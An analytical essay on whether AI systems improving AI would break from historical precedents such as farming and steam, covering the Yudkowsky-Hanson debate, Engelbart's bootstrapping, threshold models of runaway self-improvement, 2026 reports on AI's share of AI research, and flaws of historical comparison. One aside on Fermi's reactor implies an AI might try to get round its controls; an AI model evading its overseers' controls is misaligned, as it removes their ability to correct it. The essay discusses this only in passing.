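The main objection to comparing AI with farming, writing or steam is that an AI system designing better AI systems would change what does the inventing. Farming, writing and steam gave people more food, better records and more power, but the people who made the next inventions had the same kind of brain as their ancestors. The origin of language comes closest, if brains changed along with it, but natural selection made that change, not the speakers.

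### Better tools or a better worker?

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 debate with Hanson, mainly in two posts, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" and "Recursion, Magic". The summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted on the forum LessWrong lists three reasons why the development of intelligence looks discontinuous. In a cascade, one development makes others possible, as farming made villages and then full-time potters possible. In a cycle, completing a process causes more of it. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many other problems easier. All three are common in history, but Yudkowsky thought recursion was different because a recursive system gets better at making itself better. By "magic" he meant doing things that less intelligent minds had thought impossible.

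Recursive self-improvement requires more than a single improvement. Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If we run it on its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster, but it is no better at finding further improvements, so a second run gains nothing.

His post *Sustained Strong Recursion* makes the same point with money. A man who has always spent everything he earns buys a $10,000 bond, which pays him $500 a year, and he spends that too. After 50 years he still gets $500 a year. If he had reinvested the interest at the same rate, he would have about $115,000, paying more than $5,700 a year.

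Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that farming, science and computers all produced gains that led to further gains, but people could not use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better ways for those neurons to process information. An AI could make all three kinds of improvement.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He did not believe this calculation, since chips would reach physical limits. But he thought faster engineers should make faster progress, unless chips became much harder to improve just as AI took over the work. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's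 thinking in 31 seconds. Its experiments and factories would not speed up as much, so the gain would depend on how much of the work was thinking.

The evidence on literacy supports Yudkowsky's view of the past, since Vai readers were no better at general reasoning than people who could not read. But part of the loop he describes is old. In Kremer's model, gains from technology supported more inventors, though not better ones, whereas AI would allow both.

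### Hadn't people always improved their tools with tools?

Hanson answered that people had long used tools to make better tools without any one group getting far ahead of the rest. Computing was already an example. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his paper that engineers can no longer design a chip with two billion transistors without computers. But chip makers sell their chips, often to firms that will design the next generation, and engineers change jobs and publish papers. In "History of Foom", Hanson argues that such sharing made growth speed up in the first place.

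Hanson had imagined a firm, which he called UberTool, that would come to dominate most industries by repeatedly using its tools to improve those same tools. He then asked who had come closest to trying this in real life, and named Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse.

### What happened to Engelbart's team?

Engelbart's daughter Christina traces his plan to 1951. In *Learnings from a life's work* (Engelbart, 2011), she says that he drove to work the day after getting engaged and realised he had already achieved his goals of going to college, getting a steady job and starting a family. He looked for a new goal and chose to help people deal with increasingly complex and urgent problems.

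Engelbart set out his method in a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In a passage that Nielsen (2015) reproduces, he describes a way of life rather than "isolated clever tricks." People would combine hunches and trial and error with better concepts, methods and electronic aids. He expected them to train for this as carefully as programmers designed the software.

His team at the Stanford Research Institute in California built these aids and used them for its own work. If a programmer found a better way to edit text on a screen, the whole team could write the next piece of software faster. Engelbart called this bootstrapping. In December 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a mouse, on-screen editing, video conferencing and hypertext, which lets a reader jump from one document to another, as on today's web. Most computer users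 at the time used punched cards.

Engelbart recognised earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another, correctly foresaw which tools would matter, and had a skilled team working on them for years. Hanson called this a perfect storm for a takeoff, but the team did not pull ahead of other groups. Several members left in the 1970s for a new Xerox research centre, and the mouse reached the public through other companies' products.

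Thirty years after the demonstration, the forecaster Paul Saffo introduced Engelbart at an event by saying that the industry still had not worked out how to use some of Engelbart's old ideas, and that Engelbart had thirty more years of new ones (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999, *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*). According to Karabeg (2014), in *Doug Engelbart’s Unfinished Revolution*, Engelbart felt at the end of his life that people had understood and put into practice only 3.6 per cent of his vision.

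Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the failure. One was that Engelbart's tools helped with the wrong part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected better editing to make his researchers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with typewriters. The real gain would then be 2 per cent, because the hard part of research was having good ideas, and the tools did not improve the researchers' brains.

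The other reason was that the team got most of its technology from outside. If it produced 1 per cent of the advances it relied on, making its own work 50 per cent more productive would speed up its overall progress by only 0.5 per cent. It could not raise the productivity of the thousands of engineers elsewhere who were designing its computers.

Engelbart's experience is good evidence that foresight, talent and a head start do not guarantee runaway improvement, even when a team works directly on its own tools, but it is weak evidence about systems that can do the research themselves. Both of Yudkowsky's reasons would be weaker if machines had the ideas and did most of the engineering. It is also a single case and an imperfect test of UberTool, since Engelbart wanted the whole world to use his methods and never claimed that his team could take over the economy. Secrecy might have given him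 a longer lead in editing documents, but he would still have needed other people's computers.

### When does improvement run away?

Suppose one round of research makes an AI system 10 per cent better, and the better system then helps with the next round. Let *k* be the size of each round's gain divided by the size of the previous one. If *k* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 per cent, and soon become negligible. If *k* is 1.2, they are 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 per cent, and keep growing. A runaway requires *k* to stay above 1, so that each gain is larger than the last.

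| *k* | Gain in the first round | Gain in the tenth round | Ability after ten rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.02% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 52% | 9.5 |

When *k* is exactly 1, the result is ordinary exponential growth. When *k* is below 1, progress can still continue, because people can keep adding researchers and computers from outside the loop.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what determines whether a system is above the threshold. His version of *k* is

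*R* = *χa* / *σ*

where *a* is how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of that boost which survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a one-point gain could raise productivity by 30 per cent, half of that survives, and research becomes 20 per cent harder. *R* is then 0.5 × 30 / 20 = 0.75, which is too low. If the laboratory reviews and uses AI's work more efficiently, so that 80 per cent of the boost survives, *R* rises to 1.2. The laboratory has crossed the threshold without a more capable AI.

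So nobody can detect a runaway from fast progress alone. A company that doubles its staff and computers may speed up without changing *R*, while a system with *R* slightly above 1 may improve slowly at first. A runaway can also end if the remaining discoveries become so hard that *R* falls back below 1.

The speed of a runaway process depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky's example was the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, which slowed the reaction enough for the number of neutrons to double only every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Uranium does not try to get round its control rods, so Yudkowsky said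 he was using the reactor to explain the arithmetic and not as evidence about AI.

The corresponding delay in AI is the time it takes to turn a better research assistant into a better successor. In Burtsev's model, adding research effort can never make the runaway grow faster than ln *R* divided by this delay. If *R* is 1.2 and a new model takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. If *R* is 2 and the delay is one month, it could double every month. Self-improvement could therefore take years or weeks to transform the world, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it is above the threshold.

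### How much AI research was AI doing in 2026?

By 2026, AI was doing a large share of the programming at the companies that make it. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's staff went from writing code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to giving agents whole files to write. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

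Programming is only part of research, so Anthropic later tried to measure the rest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic also reported no sustained twofold speed-up in its progress. These findings are compatible, because even if Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

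In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still decide what to study. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

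An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) posted shows that the company's median researcher spent almost nothing on AI in February and about $600 a day by late August, a rate of about $150,000 per working year. The spending shows that researchers found the tools useful, or that their employer encouraged their use, but it doesn't measure how much the researchers discovered.

The companies reported all these figures themselves and chose what to measure, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Both companies have reasons to look advanced to investors, although a company worried about regulation might prefer to look slower. The rise within six months is harder to dismiss than the exact levels, because a constant bias would not produce it.

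Kirgis and colleagues provide a small outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often AI research fails, but they suggest that AI was better at carrying out a study than at judging its quality.

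*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. AI had begun contributing to frontier research, but it was finding the easier improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If an agent can't find the harder ones, finding more of the easier ones this year may leave fewer for it to find next year.

### Was the loop strong enough?

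Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of whether AI had crossed the threshold beyond which its progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

In the data, research effort had been tripling each year and algorithms had been improving at the same rate, so each year a model needed only a third as much computing as the year before to reach a given ability. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. To sustain acceleration, those 7 points alone would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

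When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure, which comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, is very likely too high. Research also depends on experiments, so people can become more productive at their own tasks without speeding up results by as much. A lower figure would put AI further below the threshold.

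Other assumptions could put it above. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. At that rate, the same growth in research effort would add 15 points to the index, so each point would need to raise productivity by only about 7.5 per cent.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain needed per point | If AI makes researchers twice as productive (4% per point) | If it makes them four times as productive (9% per point) |
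|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | About 15% | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Tenfold | About 7.5% | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. Suppose researchers' productivity rose to 1.4 times its starting level over the first 10 points, then to 4 times its starting level over the last 6. The average gain is still 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last 6 is 19 per cent per point, which is above either threshold. These numbers are invented, but an uneven rise is likely, because early coding tools saved little time and later agents could finish whole tasks.

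Two of the researchers who wrote the paper said in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that their calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a large acceleration. The estimate is therefore more useful as a guide to what to measure than as reassurance. The most important unknown is how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research from start to finish. Companies could measure this by giving some research teams a newer model than others and comparing their results.

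Even crossing the threshold would not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion, because experiments need computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A company may be able to run only a small fraction of the experiments an AI proposes.

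AI may also improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while making little progress at choosing worthwhile research questions. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Progress would then be fast until the easy improvements ran out, and then stop. Such a spurt could still change the software industry or mathematics without raising growth much elsewhere.

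### Could one project keep its lead?

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether a runaway would happen and where. Yudkowsky thought a single project could leave everyone else behind, while Hanson expected gains to spread through the economy. Economic history mostly supports Hanson. Yudkowsky asks in his own paper why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. It doesn't because knowledge crosses borders. At the time, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could cheaply adopt what others had already discovered.

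His counterexample was early humans' lead over other apes, which could not acquire human genes. Some of AI's improvements are easier to copy than others. A published algorithm spreads easily, as printing did, but a trained model kept on a company's own computers spreads only if somebody steals it. Engelbart's researchers could take what they knew to Xerox, but an AI system that does research can't move to a competitor as they could.

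A company can also use its best model before anyone else can. Willison guessed that OpenAI's spending rose steeply in late July because its staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it more than a month before the first customers did. That lead is short, but it matters more when progress is faster. A rival three months behind has 84 per cent of the leader's ability if ability doubles every year, but an eighth if it doubles every month.

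Of the six precedents, the spread of farming is the best example of one group keeping a lasting lead over equally intelligent people, since few European foragers seem to have learned to farm from the farmers who settled near them. But those farmers were a whole population living in thousands of villages that shared seeds and methods, and no single village took over the continent.

Sharing could also cause a runaway that no project could produce alone. Suppose two laboratories each turn a 10 per cent improvement into a further 7 per cent by their own efforts, so that *k* is 0.7 and neither can sustain its growth alone. If each also gains 4 per cent from the other's improvement, both advance by 11 per cent in the next round, and *k* is now 1.1. Burtsev shows that the same can happen in a larger network. Hanson expected leaks to prevent one company from taking over, but they could also help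 push the whole industry past the threshold.

To escape this dependence, a laboratory would have to produce most of the advances it used. Engelbart's team fell far short of that because other people built its computers. AI companies could automate much of their software research and still need chips, power stations and factories that belong to others. Those suppliers could limit the leading company's growth or sell the same equipment to its rivals. A lead in software would be most dangerous to everyone else if it lasted long enough for the company to gain control of these supplies too.

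## How do historical comparisons mislead?

Yudkowsky and Hanson reached opposite conclusions about AI partly because Yudkowsky compared it with the first humans and Hanson compared it with farming and industry. Learning more about those events would not show us which of them AI resembles. Such comparisons also tend to mislead in a few predictable ways.

### Lists without the failures

Lists of past singularities usually start from changes that turned out to be enormous and leave out technologies that people expected to change everything but that didn't. Nordmann, a philosopher born in 1956, gives some examples in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He had seen men walk on the Moon "with little to come of it", and nanotechnology had not affected his life at all.

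Lists of past technological revolutions can mislead because they leave out the inventions that people wrongly expected to be revolutionary. Suppose people hailed 50 inventions as the start of a new age and were right about two. Those two show that such changes happen, but the next invention people hail has only a 4 per cent chance of starting one, unless we know something more about it. For a rough idea of the real rate, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count seven or eight general-purpose technologies since 1770, and world growth has jumped only once or twice in that time. However, their count includes only technologies that had already succeeded.

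Sceptics can make the same error in reverse. On LessWrong, the writer taw compared belief in a singularity with other beliefs that a new world was coming, and claimed that none had come true. But a correct prediction of railways or computers would probably not be on taw's list, because people remember it as a good forecast rather than as belief in a new world.

### Dates, causes and labels

People choose the dates of great changes in hindsight, and different choices lead to different forecasts. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) dates farming to about 10,000 years ago, which is close to when the first crops were grown. In one of Hanson's growth models, farming becomes the largest part of the economy only in 4700 BC, more than 3,000 years later. Either date is a reasonable choice for the start of the farming era.

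The date chosen for the start of farming affects any forecast that assumes the industrial era will last for as many doublings as the farming era did. If farming began 10,000 years ago and gave way to industry in 1730, the farming era lasted about eleven doublings of 860 years each. If it began in 4700 BC, it lasted seven and a half. At 15 years per doubling, the industrial era would last 170 years in the first case and 112 in the second.

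Another error is to assume that changes of similar size had similar causes. Farming and industry both made growth many times faster, but engineers improved steam engines deliberately, while nobody planned the changes that domestication made to wheat. We can't infer from the size of these two jumps whether AI shares a cause with either.

A single word can also cover many different changes. "Steam" includes Watt's engine, which added almost nothing to productivity growth in its first decades, and the railways, ships and factory engines that together added far more after 1850. A writer can therefore cite Watt to show that new technology takes effect slowly, or the railways to show the opposite. "Writing" covers grain accounts, the alphabet and mass literacy, which appeared thousands of years apart. "AI" has the same problem, because it covers both today's chatbots and a hypothetical machine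 that redesigns itself.

### Why past cases work for tunnels

A forecaster can take an outside view, which uses the statistics of a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to the new one), or an inside view, which uses the details of the case itself, such as the plan and the likely obstacles. Hanson quotes this distinction from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

The outside view is often better for everyday tasks. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is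 also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has promoted the same method for budgeting roads, railways and tunnels. Suppose a city expects a tunnel to cost $1 billion. Of 100 similar tunnels, 50 cost at least 30 per cent more than planned, and 20 of those cost at least 60 per cent more. A budget of $1.3 billion then has an even chance of being enough, and one of $1.6 billion has a four in five chance.

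A city planning a tunnel can use the record of earlier tunnels to judge its reasons for thinking its own will be different. Many earlier planners probably thought their tunnels were special, and the overruns show how often they were wrong. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Plato asks what stops software managers from claiming that their project differs from others as much as a cat differs from a human. The other speaker replies that managers who say this are fools. We can agree because we have seen many software projects, but we have no similar record of people claiming that the next singularity will be different.

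A forecast from two or three cases is weak even if they all have the same cause. Suppose each jump in growth is an independent random draw from the same distribution of possible sizes. After two jumps, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. After *n* jumps, the chance that the next one falls within their range is (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

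| Past cases | Chance that the next one falls within their range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 98% |

Hanson's series contains two economic jumps, or three if we include the jump from animal brains to human hunters. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. That estimate seems about right for so few cases. It may even be a little optimistic, because it assumes that all of them belong in the same series.

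### Hanson and Yudkowsky on reference classes

In his 2008 post, Hanson complained that almost everyone who wrote about a future singularity took an inside view, meaning they reasoned about details, where errors build up quickly. He looked instead at four past transitions, to animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each seemed to give its first adopters a smaller advantage than the one before. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more on everyone else. He concluded that an AI in somebody's basement would not take over the world.

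One of his explanations for the shrinking advantage was that the economy now doubles in fewer generations. At 25 years per generation, output took about 34 generations to double in the farming era and takes less than one today. He admitted that this reason depends on the length of a generation, and new versions of software can appear far more often than new human generations. His other reasons were that people now share information better, so others can adopt an invention instead of being displaced by its inventors, and that interdependent groups find it harder to displace each other.

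Hanson warned readers to expect excuses for why the next singularity would be an exception, like the dotcom-era claim that the old rules did not apply to internet companies. The warning is useful against wishful thinking, but people could also use it to dismiss real differences between AI and farming without examining them.

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *The Weak Inside View* that the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket that has never flown because they can predict how each part will behave. Past results are a better guide for familiar projects that people tend to be too optimistic about. But when the underlying causes have changed, he thought predictions based on past results would fail too, and that the best we can do is reason about those causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favours one side.

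His example was again computer chips. He expected their steady improvement to speed up if much faster minds designed them, although he would not say by how much. One reader replied that each generation of chips already needed more help from computers just to keep the same pace. The reader added that people who bet on chips improving faster or slower than the trend had failed, while those who followed the graph had succeeded.

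A plausible inside view can easily omit something important, as the reader's reply shows. Before 2008, a person could have reasoned that better design software should make chips improve faster and faster, without noticing that chips were also getting harder to design. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which his method had been tried against extrapolation, so he had no track record to cite.

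In a later post, *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson argued that whether two things are similar depends on what we want to know. If we want to know whether a hammer would look good on a wall, its texture and colour matter, so a mask of the same colour is a good comparison. The mask is useless for judging how hard the hammer is to carry, which depends on weight and volume. Hanson claimed that economists' ideas about growth and innovation were the right ones for comparing AI with farming and industry, and later added that thousands of researchers had tested such ideas over decades.

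In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that Hanson drew all his conclusions about the hammer from examining it, not from comparing it with other objects. He also objected that calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" came close to assuming the conclusion. We need some idea of how AI would cause growth before we can know which of its features matter.

Yudkowsky was right that Hanson's outside view contains an inside view, because Hanson's choice of growth economics depends on a view about what AI will do. However, Yudkowsky's own ideas about intelligence had been tested much less, which is a good reason to doubt his more confident conclusions. Counting past transitions could not settle their disagreement about how likely a single programmed AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 per cent and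 thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky later called such disputes "reference class tennis". If one AI project leaves everyone behind, he wrote, people will say AI was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say AI was like farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare AI to a failed prophecy. Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the argument with one projection and had offered many other reasons. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) suggests consulting several reference classes and speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

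### Counting jumps in technology

A larger and more systematic sample would avoid some of these problems. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for sudden jumps in measures of technological progress, to provide a starting estimate of how likely AI is to improve suddenly. Researchers could then adjust that estimate using evidence about AI itself.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 trends and measured each sudden jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and a new invention raised it by 250, the jump was worth 125 years. Ten events had clearly and abruptly added more than a century of progress to some measure, and five more had added between ten and a hundred years.

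These figures don't show how often technology jumps in general. According to *Discontinuous Progress*, the project looked for jumps partly by checking technologies that other people had already called discontinuous. AI Impacts (2015) says it picked trends that might contain large jumps, and calls the resulting frequency a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The method can also miss jumps in trends that nobody thought to examine.

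A separate, rougher survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent. It quotes an AI Impacts figure of 32 per cent for trends with at least one large, clear jump. It also suggests that perhaps only a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the survey's own figure to 8 per cent. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on which technologies people examine and how strictly they define a discontinuity.

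Even an accurate frequency would mislead if readers ignored the period it covers. If 32 per cent of trends had a jump and each trend covered 150 years (an invented figure), the chance of a jump in any one decade would be about 2.5 per cent. Someone who applied the 32 per cent to AI over the next ten years would overestimate the risk more than tenfold.

A jump in one measure also need not change society. A weapon could double its range overnight and leave the economy as it was. Conversely, AI Impacts did not class printing as a large, clear discontinuity, although Dittmar found that cities with presses grew much faster. The AI Impacts study is useful for judging whether AI's abilities might leap ahead, but not whether economic growth would follow. AI Impacts called the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around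 the development of AGI*.

### How the choice of comparison changes the advice

People who agree on the facts about AI can recommend different policies because they have different comparisons in mind. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) varies the comparison deliberately, setting AI beside three earlier technologies in turn.

| AI compared with | Main similarity | Advice that follows |
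|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Rare but irreversible disasters | Outside audits, incident reports, export controls |
| The industrial revolution | Machines take over tasks across the economy | Retraining, wage insurance, competition policy |
| Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones | Wide use, with production in few hands | Prepare for market concentration and loss of privacy |

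Makrehchi recommends using all three, which is better than choosing one. But a comparison can fail at the point the advice depends on. Nuclear export controls work partly because bombs need rare materials and complex facilities. Makrehchi notes that AI models can spread easily once somebody releases them, so export controls would have to target something scarcer, such as advanced chips.

He also claims that history contains no true singularity, because societies eventually absorbed even the largest shocks. His examples include the Black Death, the industrial revolution and the exchange of plants, animals and diseases that began when Columbus reached the Americas. This claim reflects the viewpoint of the survivors, since that exchange destroyed many Native American societies. And if any past change had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the lack of such a case in our history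 is weak evidence that one can't happen.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreement about AI's importance is largely disagreement about history. It contrasts "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps differ over whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovation will keep speeding up. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

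Historical patterns can mislead sceptics too. Modis, who criticised Kurzweil's exponential curves, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini report that American use had reached about 92 per cent and was still rising. Modis had offered the forecast only as a rough idea, but it shows that expecting a limit doesn't tell us where it is.

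Evidence that looks independent can also contain hidden historical assumptions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the extrapolations of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied instead on surveys of AI experts. Fisher and Severini suspect many of those experts had already absorbed the same ideas. If so, the surveys partly repeat the extrapolations Bostrom rejected.

Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists must show that thinking machines are possible, that history follows a stable pattern and that progress will stay exponential. The last two requirements are too strict. Hanson's argument that firms could copy machine workers cheaply would still work if history had no pattern. Nobody can settle what AI will do in 2100, but researchers can already measure how much of their own work it does, so the dispute is more technical for the next few years than for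 the distant future.

If governments and companies believe that powerful AI is inevitable, each will race to build it first, which could help make the belief true. Nordmann makes a similar point about computer chips. Chipmakers adopted the past trend as a target and spent vast sums to meet it, so the trend continued partly because people had planned for it. That makes it poor evidence that technologies without such a plan will follow a similar curve.

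### Nordmann's grandmother

Nordmann doubted that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime mattered much less. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and argued that this is not the same as technological progress.

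He also gave an example of careless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. The rate would have reached 1.4 million bits a minute by then if it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but only 173, or about 22 letters, if it had kept rising by the same amount each year. We can't tell from two measurements which curve to use, and neither curve accounts for the concentration that each message required.

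Nordmann's own list, like the lists he criticises, depends on which inventions its author selects, as one reader pointed out. Another reader replied with dozens of changes since about 1957, including medical scanners, satellites, mobile phones and online shops. Child mortality is better evidence because it measures a result, but it can't keep falling by large amounts once few children die. The second reader also noted that a singularity doesn't require past technology to have accelerated. Nordmann's criticism is therefore strong against Kurzweil's curves but does little to weaken Good's argument, which is about what a machine could do.

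### What if we refused all comparisons?

If we ignored history and asked only how AI works, we couldn't check our theories against past events. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson admitted that his theory was less testable than one in physics, but said economists often make useful forecasts about unprecedented situations.

People who reject historical comparisons can also be relying on one without saying so. Holtz objected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* that two transitions are too few to show a series, and that calling them "phase shifts" makes them sound like the products of a law. Ege Erdil replied that we can't simply assume that today's growth rate will last forever either. Someone who expects growth of 3 per cent for the next century is using the last century or two as the reference class and ignoring everything before.

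Precedents are best used to test proposed causes. The 5,000 years between the first written tablets and the industrial revolution are evidence against the claim that better storage of knowledge soon raises growth. Farming and industry disprove the claim that growth can't become many times faster. One good case is enough for either conclusion, but forecasting the date or size of the next change requires many.

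### Testing a comparison

Hanson and Yudkowsky each suggested a useful check on such comparisons during their argument. Yudkowsky proposed listing the past events as plain facts, without a shared label such as "singularity", and asking how informative they still seem about AI. Hanson proposed asking what a comparison leaves out, why leaving it out is acceptable, and how well people have done with similar comparisons before.

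The table applies these checks and some others to the common claim that AI is like electricity and so will take about forty years to raise productivity substantially.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe both cases without the shared label | Factory owners had to replace shafts and buildings. Firms that adopt AI have to change software, jobs and rules. |
| Name the cause, and check that AI shares it | Reorganisation delays both, but AI seldom needs a new building and may do some of the reorganising. |
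| Move the starting date | Forty years takes us to 1996 if AI began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, or to 2062 if it began with ChatGPT in 2022. |
| Look for missing cases | The claim ignores technologies that paid off sooner and those that never did. |
| Try it on a case whose outcome we know | It correctly predicts that computers would take decades, but not that their boost to growth would fade after 2004. |
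| Decide what would prove it wrong | Productivity growth that rises across most industries by the early 2030s and stays high because of AI. |

The comparison with electricity is a good reason to expect some delay, but it doesn't support the figure of forty years. That would require showing that reorganising a firm around software takes as long as rebuilding a factory.
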